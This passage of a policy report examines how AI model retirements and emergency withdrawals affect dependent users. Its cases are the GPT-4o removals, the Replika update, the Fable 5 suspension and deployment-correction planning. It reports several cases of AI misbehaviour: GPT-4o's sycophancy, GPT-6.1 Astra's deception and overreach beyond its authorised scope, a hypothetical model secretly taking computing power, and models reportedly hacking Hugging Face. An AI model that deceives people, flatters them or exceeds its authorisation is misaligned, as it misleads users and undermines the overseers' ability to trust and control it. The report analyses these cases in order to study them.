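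The regression is less precise than it looks. Commits responding to the same retirement share a notice period, so thousands of commits contain only about a dozen independent tests of notice. When Kim compared retirements instead of commits, longer notice still went with fewer late migrations, but the correlation was moderate and could be due to chance (−0.53, p = 0.06, 13 retirements). The short notices also come mostly from Anthropic and the long ones from OpenAI, so any other difference between the two companies' customers would look like an effect of notice. When Kim added Google, assuming its main models had a year's notice, the coefficient shrank to −0.95, which would leave 74% of migrations late with 180 days' notice and 59% with 365.

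Even an early shutdown date may do little good if customers don't believe it. In early March 2026, Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June. From February to July, programmers migrated at a nearly constant 23 to 29 commits a week, with no rush before or after either date. By contrast, in the week after each of three Claude shutdowns, Kim counted 25 times as many fixes as in a normal week.

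Google may also have kept some old requests working by sending them to a newer model, as it later did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That would explain why there was no rush, but it can't have covered everyone, since the silent failure that lasted for weeks followed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### What the GitHub data leave out

Kim's method could detect a migration only in public code, and only if the commit message named the old model. The method probably exaggerates lateness in two ways. One of the search terms, "model_not_found", is an error that programmers mostly see after a shutdown, so the search was better at finding late repairs than early upgrades. Kim also excluded commits made more than 30 days before the announcement, which removed programmers who had already chosen to move to a better model.

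Other gaps could instead hide late applications. An application that broke and was abandoned does not appear in the data. Kim's search also kept at most 200 to 300 results per query and period, so it may have missed some of the migrations made in the rush after a big shutdown. The 82% therefore covers only the migrations Kim could find, and the late share of all affected applications could be higher or lower.

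Many people who depend on a model never commit code. Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* told users of its workflow service that requests for the old models would go to GPT-4.1 and that they didn't need to do anything. The old name might remain in the menu. For two models that OpenAI retired in August 2026, however, Make warned that workflows would stop unless users chose a new model, and GitHub has no record of how many did.

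Research on software libraries gives some idea of how programmers respond to warnings. When the maintainers of a library deprecate a function, it normally keeps working for at least one more release, and programs that use it produce a warning. Kim cites Robbes, Lungu and Röthlisberger (2012), who found that many users of deprecated Smalltalk functions never reacted. Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli (2018) found that Java programmers largely ignored the warnings and never updated most of their uses of deprecated functions.

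Ignoring such a warning is often sensible, because a programmer can keep the old version of the library. Kim's results suggest that many programmers act no sooner when the warning is about a commercial model, even though nobody can keep using the model after the provider shuts it down. The two kinds of study aren't directly comparable, though, because Kim's data exclude programs that never changed, which the library research counted.

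### OpenAI's shutdown of 23 October 2026

Kim finished too early to include the largest retirement so far. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI gave 184 days' notice that it would shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and several other models, along with their fine-tuned versions, all on a single day.

The notice contained mistakes. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, includes a correction that text-embedding-3-small, a model used for search, was not being retired. One programmer pointed out that the October list included gpt-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI had already switched off in March. The list also gave the alias gpt-4-turbo without the dated snapshot behind it, so customers who had pinned the snapshot couldn't tell from the list whether it would be retired too.

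Customers with fine-tuned models had the most to lose and some of the least clear information. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), a technology blog post, noted that OpenAI's page still said fine-tuned models were not affected, in a sentence left over from retirements in 2023. The 2026 list, further up the same page, gave those models a shutdown date.

Customers who missed the date also have little time to recover. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, 75 days after the shutdown, but 45% of the late migrations in Kim's study took more than three months. In July a programmer in the forum thread listed four models that customers could still fine-tune, all versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. OpenAI has since scheduled all four to shut down on 14 January, so a customer who retrained on one of them would soon have to move again.

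The shutdown seems to have gone ahead on time. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), a report in the Brazilian technology magazine BIT, said four days later that OpenAI had taken the models out of operation, and mentioned no specific outages. A month after the shutdown, no recent thread title in the deprecations section of OpenAI's forum was a complaint about an application it had broken. Programmers there were mostly discussing later retirements, such as those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini.

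This is weak evidence that little broke. A programmer who gets a 404 error can usually find the cause without posting on a forum, and many of the affected applications may not have had a programmer looking at them by then. Kim's regression predicts a late share of about 64% for 184 days' notice, and older retirements with similar notice suggest a share closer to 80%. Even if most of those late migrations were repairs, only about a quarter of them would have appeared within the first month.

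Repeating Kim's count could test this, and could also test the effect of notice more fairly. On the same day in April, OpenAI announced that another group of models would shut down on 23 July, with 92 days' notice, half as long as the October group had. Comparing the two groups would hold the provider and the announcement date constant. The comparison would be imperfect, because the July group was mostly specialised models for coding, audio and search, whose users may react faster or slower than people still running GPT-4.

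## The removals of GPT-4o and users' reliance on its manner

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 without notice, restored it within days, and removed it again in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Thousands of users protested its replacement, even though the newer model answered normally. Many missed GPT-4o's manner, meaning its warmth, its conversational style and the way it handled personal or creative subjects.

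### The sequence of events

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. According to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so people had more than a year to get used to it.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Old conversations reopened in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that consumers had no deprecation period, while API customers kept the old models.

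The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it." By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

However, users who chose GPT-4o did not always get it. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models mid-conversation if the subject was sensitive or emotional, whatever the user had selected. People who valued GPT-4o for those conversations had therefore lost some of their access to it again.

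On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular task) until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

GPT-4o also stayed in the API, but not the version ChatGPT's users knew. On 17 February OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias that gave programmers the version running in ChatGPT. The newest pinned snapshot dates from November 2024, and Wu notes that OpenAI never published a snapshot of the later version that ChatGPT ran. OpenAI will shut down the remaining snapshots on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, according to its deprecation page.

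### What OpenAI had not foreseen

A few days after the GPT-5 launch, Heath interviewed Turley for the technology news site The Verge in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. Turley said that failing to keep offering GPT-4o for at least a while was "a miss".

OpenAI already knew that some people were becoming attached to ChatGPT, and Altman wrote that the company had tracked this for about a year. Turley had not expected users to feel so strongly about one model rather than the whole product. He also thought GPT-5 had addressed much of the criticism of GPT-4o, including complaints about its tone.

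OpenAI had also, in effect, used the price of a subscription as a guide to reliance. It kept the old models on the $200-a-month Pro plan because it expected power users there to want them. Turley said the company had not realised how many such users it had on cheaper plans.

Heath asked why OpenAI had replaced the model for everyone instead of using a staged rollout. Turley said the reason was simplicity, not cost, because users had repeatedly told the company that choosing between models was tiring. This was probably true of most users, but it gave OpenAI no information about the minority who had chosen a model and wanted to keep it.

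The problem did not show up in the company's usage figures either. Turley said that usage and growth looked good after the launch, and that staff also had to spend time where power users gather, "because the data might not actually show their sentiment adequately."

In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman also wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly deprecate models that users "depended on in their workflows".

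Earlier events had suggested that people could mourn a model. On 2 August, five days before the launch, about 200 people attended a mock funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's retired Claude 3 models. Platformer noted that it was easy to dismiss many of them as eccentrics. A much larger case had occurred two and a half years earlier.

### Replika's update in 2023

Replika is an AI companion app, and roughly half of its users treat the companion as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to join in now answered, "let's change the subject."

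In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used language models to classify 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023 as positive, negative or neutral. The daily number of negative posts rose from 23 before the update to 141 after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022.

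The effect on mental health is harder to judge. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding that the share of posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the update. In the posts that De Freitas and colleagues collected, that amounts to about 4 posts before the update and 63 after it. The rise is proportionally large, but Reddit posts come from people who felt strongly enough to write, so they cannot show what share of Replika's users suffered.

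The same researchers also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things and rate their reactions from 0 to 100. The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favourite app (75.4) as by losing their Replika (74.9). But they expected to mourn their Replika (64.0) more than any other product, and only a pet scored higher (74.8). The users came from Replika's online communities, so they were probably unusually devoted. Still, their answers suggest that attachment involves more than annoyance at losing a useful product.

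Replika had meant to remove a feature available only to subscribers, but users of the free version also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. OpenAI similarly reversed its removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, but after one day instead of seven weeks.

### Practical reliance and attachment

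A person relies on a model practically if some task goes worse without it, and is attached to it if losing it hurts even when the replacement does the task equally well. A better replacement can solve the practical problem, but it may not help someone who wanted that particular model.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, looked for practical reliance and attachment in the protest of August 2025, using 1,482 English posts published on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 13% of posts expressed practical reliance, 27% expressed attachment and 6.3% expressed both, while 59% fitted none of the ten themes.

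One user described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice a huge blow. Another had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that it was no longer Rui without GPT-4o, so another model inside ChatGPT would not have replaced it for this user.

The two percentages are less reliable than they look. Lai puts one-sided emotional bonding under practical reliance in the definitions but describes it as attachment in the results. Each of the ten themes belongs to one of the two groups, and 611 posts received at least one theme, yet the counts for the two groups add up to only 501 different posts. The researchers agreed on 95% of their decisions, but most themes were absent from most posts, which makes agreement easy. After correction for chance, their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.51).

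The sample is also narrow. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them.

Lai then tested whether the loss of choice had turned private complaints into a protest about rights. A program searched the posts for phrases about losing a choice and for language about rights, consent or having a say. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9% of the others. Language of grief and friendship did not differ clearly between the two groups. Rights language was most common, at 52%, in posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of these. Lai describes the loss of choice as a key catalyst, but this evidence is weak support for that claim. Only 72 posts complained explicitly about losing a choice, and an angry person may well use both kinds of language without one leading to the other.

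Wu studied a much larger set of 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, did the sorting. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count towards two reasons:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
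| Style of interaction or quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal help with work, study or other activities | 11.4% |

Practical help is last on the list, and 63% of the posts that mentioned it also mentioned trust or a relationship, so the two kinds of dependency often went together in this group. However, Wu's checks are unfinished. So far they cover 200 posts and only the reasons, and the models and a human researcher agreed least on practical help. The hashtag also probably attracted people who were attached to GPT-4o more than people who quietly rebuilt a workflow.

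Users can rely on a model's manner for entirely practical reasons. Willison quotes a Reddit user who needed GPT-4o for creative collaboration and roleplay and whose work had suffered with GPT-5. Programmers have made similar complaints about other models on OpenAI's developer forum. In one thread from 2026, a programmer asked the company to keep two old speech models because "familiar voices matter". In another, a programmer warned that losing an image model might break the visual identity of a game, whose new pictures need to match the old ones.

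*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared comments in Japanese and English. It quotes expressions of attachment in both languages, along with complaints that the new model reasoned badly and contradicted itself. A provider reading such comments would need to separate the complaints about reasoning from the expressions of attachment, because it can fix poor reasoning in the next version.

### How many people 0.1% is

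Before the February removal, OpenAI had six months to find out why people wanted GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that some Plus and Pro users had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to other models, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. It justified the removal partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

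Fortune (2026) worked out what this could mean, using an estimate of 100 million daily users:

0.1% × 100,000,000 = 100,000 people

The true number was probably higher. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Fortune's estimate would be right only if each of them used it on just one day a week, the minimum for a weekly user, which averages to 100 million users a day. If they used it on three days a week on average, there were 300 million users a day, and 0.1% of them is 300,000 people. OpenAI's percentage is rounded, so either estimate could be off by up to half.

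A daily figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o on other days. If 100,000 people chose it on an average day and each user did so on two days a week, it would have 350,000 weekly users (100,000 × 7 ÷ 2).

The percentage was low partly because most users could not choose GPT-4o. Since August 2025 only paying users had been able to select it, and GPT-5 or a successor was the default even for them. If 5% of ChatGPT users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

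The share is relevant to the cost of keeping the model, but it measures use rather than reliance. In August, Altman had said that OpenAI would decide how long to keep GPT-4o based on usage. Days later, Turley said that usage data might not show what power users felt.

The number of protesters is not a reliable measure of how many users relied on GPT-4o's manner. Small (2026) reports that over 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model. Even if all of them used it daily, they would be about a fifth of the 100,000 daily users Fortune reported. The rest may have cared less or may not have heard of the petition.

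### What changed with two weeks' notice

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to ChatGPT users | None | 15 days |
| Continued access | Pro plan and API | Custom GPTs for business, enterprise and education customers until 3 April; older snapshots in the API |
| Control over the new model's tone | Early preview of preset personalities | Preset styles and settings for warmth and enthusiasm |
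| OpenAI's response to the protest | Promised to restore the model the next day | Went ahead |
| Posts with the #keep4o hashtag | Sharp peak | Higher peak that lasted longer |

Notice and better controls did not make the protest smaller. Wu found that posting rose quickly after the January announcement and peaked around the retirement. Notice may still have been useful. In August, OpenAI gave in after a day, which removed the main reason to keep protesting, and by February the campaign had had six months to organise. The two weeks of notice also gave people time to protest before they lost the model.

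The notice was far shorter than the six months OpenAI normally gives API customers. After the August removal, Platformer had argued that ordinary users deserved several months too. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking its promise of "plenty of notice", but Turley had promised only a heads-up, which users did get.

Business customers had 64 days from the announcement to rebuild their Custom GPTs. This probably helped people with a practical dependency, though neither Lai nor Wu compares workflow complaints between the two removals. Some individual users may have had to adapt twice, because OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 was one of the two models OpenAI had improved in response to GPT-4o's users.

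Longer notice would not have met the protesters' main demands. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, 46% were calls for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% were for access to GPT-4o, and only 12% were for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement. Notice could at least give people attached to the model a chance to say goodbye, which one user in Lai's study regretted not having in August.

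Users could set the new model's tone to "Friendly", but OpenAI did not intend to replace the relationships some had formed with GPT-4o. Fortune reports that users found GPT-5.2 different partly because of added guardrails, which checked for signs of health problems and discouraged such relationships. OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements.

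### Whether attachment is a reason to keep a model

Critics of GPT-4o saw the attachment itself as a fault. The model tended to flatter and agree with its users, and in April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that made this worse. OpenAI later acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. By February 2026 the company faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned the model. Turley said he had not wanted to build ChatGPT to be someone's only and best friend.

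VentureBeat reports a more ambitious version of this argument from one critic, who saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence against the model. According to the critic, GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. But people also campaign to save libraries and hospitals, so a protest shows only that users want something. Other evidence, such as records of harmful conversations, is needed to show that they would be better off without it.

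*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) measured whether the newer models had become less empathetic and found that they had not. It suggests that the protest was a grief reaction to the replacement, not a rational judgement that the new models were less capable. But a user can know that two models are equally empathetic and still miss one of them, just as a patient may miss a doctor who has been replaced by an equally kind one. The finding does not show that these users' loss was imaginary, but it does imply that OpenAI is unlikely to satisfy them by making its models more empathetic.

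Supporters of GPT-4o wrote that it had helped them through anxiety and depression, and De Freitas and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI companions reduced loneliness. *Alignment Is Not Enough* argues that such bonds deserve moral weight because of what they mean to the people in them. In about 13% of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, the writers objected to GPT-4o's users being called deluded or addicted. Some of the hostility came from inside OpenAI, where a member of the technical staff had publicly hoped that the model would die soon.

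Grief at losing GPT-4o is weak evidence for keeping it, though, because people also suffer when they give up things that harm them. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare the health of similar users who kept the model and users who lost it, and neither the protest studies nor the Replika data include this comparison.

The case for removing the model carefully is stronger than for keeping it indefinitely. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison discusses, pointed out that a chatbot should be more cautious about life advice, but that someone who already relies on it for that could be hurt if it suddenly stops giving it. This concern is greatest for the vulnerable users whom the critics want to protect. Longer notice would give them more time to find other support, but would also prolong their use of the model.

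## Withdrawals made for safety, with little or no notice

OpenAI could choose when to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but a provider that discovers a dangerous fault in a model may have to withdraw it the same day. Customers then have no time to look for their dependencies on it beforehand, and learn of them from the outage.

The risk of breaking customers' applications can also make a provider slow to act. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes two early withdrawals that were easy. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta removed its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many people to build on it. The paper predicts, as a concern rather than a finding, that companies would be less willing to remove a model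 built into many products because customers, shareholders and possibly regulators would press them to keep it.

In principle, a provider can compare the costs of acting now and acting later. Giving notice is worthwhile only if:

customers' losses avoided by giving notice > harm per day × days of notice

Suppose a fault does $2 million of harm a day, and a week's notice would cut customers' losses from $30 million to $10 million. The provider should give notice, because this saves customers $20 million and the extra week of harm costs $14 million. But if notice would only cut losses from $15 million to $5 million, the saving is less than the harm, and the provider should withdraw the model at once. A provider that does not know how its users depend on the model cannot tell which case it is in. Customers' losses hardly matter if the fault could help someone start a pandemic, but the harm a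 fault could do is often uncertain or disputed.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update got through testing.

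The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, staff checked the update in several ways, including an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one.

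| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Included no test for sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
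| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns of a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call."

The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn good ratings of the same kind. Someone who asks whether to quit a job and gets enthusiastic encouragement may well rate the answer highly, even if the advice is bad.

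The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback probably broke few new dependencies, because the update had been out for only four days.

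OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not actively announced it, so users who noticed odd advice that weekend had little information about the cause. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people now used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. It recognised the importance of this large unmapped dependency only after the model had begun giving worse advice.

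Afterwards OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, including deception and personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to offer some new versions to volunteers first and to announce even small updates. These measures could help find faults in a new version but were not designed to identify who relied on an old one. In August OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice.

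### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

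CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

The partial restriction became a complete withdrawal because the provider knew too little about its users. Checking every account holder's passport would not have been enough, because many people reach a model through another company's product. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls to check users' nationality.

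On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

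Anthropic complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding. It argued that the bypass was narrow and enabled only routine defensive work that weaker models, including competitors', could also do. It also said that no provider can yet prevent every bypass, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

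Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. There is also a reasonable case for acting first, because officials who hear of a bypass in a very capable model cannot be sure on the first day that it is narrow, and two weeks of testing would be too long if it were broad. But Anthropic had already found by the evening of the order that other public models could discover the same weaknesses, and the government could have checked this quickly. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June credited the negotiations with "significant progress" and noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on security assessments.

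The effect on customers is harder to establish. Anthropic apologised for the disruption, but neither of its statements includes an estimate of how many applications failed. It said Fable 5 was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", which presumably counts everyone who could have used it. Far fewer can have depended on it, because it had been available for only three days, as long as Galactica. The same order six months after launch would probably have done much more damage. Most customers could probably return to the model they had used the week before, though anyone who had already rewritten their prompts for Fable 5 would have had to restore the old ones.

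### How the repair changed Fable 5

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, as it did for flagged requests at launch.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and Fable 5 launched with a much larger one than any earlier model. The new classifier flags harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging. Programmers who tested Fable 5 in June therefore got a somewhat different service under the same name in July. Pinning a model version would not have prevented this change, because the classifier is separate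 from the model.

Anthropic's statement does not give the rate of these false alarms. Even a low rate can affect AI agents, which may send the model a hundred requests in the course of one task. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of requests, and each request is independent of the others, the chance that Opus 4.8 will handle at least one step is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63, or 63%

False alarms probably cluster in certain kinds of code. A security company might get them all day while a travel agency gets none, so an average rate would be of little use to either.

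According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days of the model's return about restrictions on coding tasks and basic biology questions. The coding complaints fit the trade-off Anthropic had announced, but the biology complaints are harder to explain because the new classifier was aimed at cybersecurity. These users may have run into safeguards that had been in place since the launch but that they had too little time to notice in June.

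When Fable 5 returned, most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, which Anthropic later extended to 12 July. After that, they would have to buy credits. Someone whose work depended on the model therefore had to recheck its price as well as its behaviour.

### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

A provider that finds a fault before launch can withdraw the model without breaking anyone's application. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed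 within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

Customers kept GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. They missed out on an improvement but lost nothing they were already using, so they needed no fallback.

Waiting until after the launch to withdraw the model could have harmed customers. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the new model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, so customers would probably have given it longer tasks and checked its work less often. They would then have relied on it most where deception is hardest to notice, and a later withdrawal would have interrupted those tasks.

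In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a launch partly because of deception. The decision also fits the promise it made after the sycophancy rollback. Before that promise, its deception evaluations had mostly tracked progress and had not directly blocked launches.

Testing before launch can prevent a withdrawal only if it finds the fault. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025. Testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the government had a report of a bypass three days after the release. Providers therefore also need a plan for withdrawing models that people already use.

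### Fallbacks and partial restrictions

O'Brien and colleagues based their advice on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. They recommend that providers prepare several kinds of restriction, so that they can choose something less drastic than a shutdown. The first two columns of the table summarise their proposals, and the third lists the dependencies each restriction would probably break.

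| Restriction | Examples | What would probably break |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Block suspected misusers, or serve only an approved list | All use by customers who are wrongly blocked or missing from the list |
| On frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Large batches of work, agents, and services at their busiest times |
| On capabilities or features | Filter answers, shorten the text a model can read at once, or stop fine-tuning | Legitimate work that resembles misuse, and prompts that exceed the new limit |
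| On types of use | Ban high-stakes applications, or stop the model from using outside tools | Customers in the banned field, and agents that need those tools |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market | Every application without a fallback |

A fallback is whatever a customer uses when the model is unavailable, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or a human operator. O'Brien and colleagues advise providers to agree on fallbacks in advance with customers whose work affects people's safety. Contracts should require these customers to have a fallback and should let the provider restrict the model. Any promise of continuous service should include exceptions, because the provider could otherwise feel pressure to restore a dangerous model too early. In an emergency, the provider would contact these customers first and might compensate others with refunds or credits.

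The paper illustrates this with an invented case in which criminals and political groups misuse agents built on a company's model. The company cuts the number of requests allowed per hour, but exempts emergency services and energy companies on a list it drew up earlier. It then contacts safety-critical customers missing from the list to discuss other systems.

To draw up such a list, a provider must already know its users' most important dependencies. It could miss a water utility that sends a few requests a year, or a hospital that uses the model through a supplier's product. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this gap, and their questions for future research include which users are most at risk and what would happen to them if a company pulled a model.

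An earlier model is a convenient fallback because the customer's prompts may once have suited it, but it may have the same fault as the withdrawn model. In another of the paper's scenarios, a company discovers that its model has been secretly taking computing power from other users' requests, and refuses to restore any earlier model until it has tested them all. Fable 5's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 only because the government's order did not cover it. Anthropic argued in its defence that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. If the government had accepted this but still thought the capability too dangerous, it might have ordered the withdrawal of Opus 4.8 too.

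Approved lists can also fail for security reasons. In a third scenario, a company considers keeping its model available to trusted customers but cuts them off too, because attackers could break into their accounts.

Customers may not prepare working fallbacks, even if a contract requires them to. The researchers acknowledge this risk, and it seems serious, because Tursio and Verint had trouble with replacement models even without an emergency. A human fallback also needs enough staff who still know how to do the work, and a company may no longer have them a few years after automating it.

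Preparation could at least reduce hesitation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest setting thresholds in advance and deciding who may act on them. In the scenario about stolen computing power, the system automatically closes to all but essential users when customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. At five in the morning, while the chief executive is asleep, the head of the security team shuts the model down completely, as the company's plan allows, without first having to debate the effects on unknown customers.

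The researchers also worry that a careful company will lose customers to less careful rivals. They suggest industry-wide standards, or a shared fund to cover part of the losses, like shipowners' mutual insurance clubs. Kim found that few programmers switched providers after a model's retirement, which is somewhat reassuring. But those programmers could usually move to a newer model from the same company, which might not be possible after a sudden withdrawal.

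All of this advice was illustrated with invented cases. The suspension of Fable 5 partly tested it. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and then brought back Fable 5 with a stronger filter, so partial restrictions helped end the outage. But on 12 June, Anthropic had no restriction ready that would have satisfied the order without a shutdown.

### Legal powers to withdraw a model

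According to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026), the order of 12 June appears to be the first time the US government forced a commercial AI product offline. The Pentagon's ban on Claude earlier that year applied only to the department and its partners. The June order restricted users by nationality, even though an American could use the bypass that caused concern just as well, probably because export controls govern which foreigners may receive a technology.

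The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to maintain a working way to suspend a model, throttle it (limit how much people can use it) or switch it off, according to an article published by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who supports the bill. The bill followed an incident in which OpenAI models hacked into the systems of the startup Hugging Face. A provider that can throttle a model could limit its use instead of shutting it down, but would still need to know which customers a lower limit would harm.

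The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a more explicit power to request, under Article 93, that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

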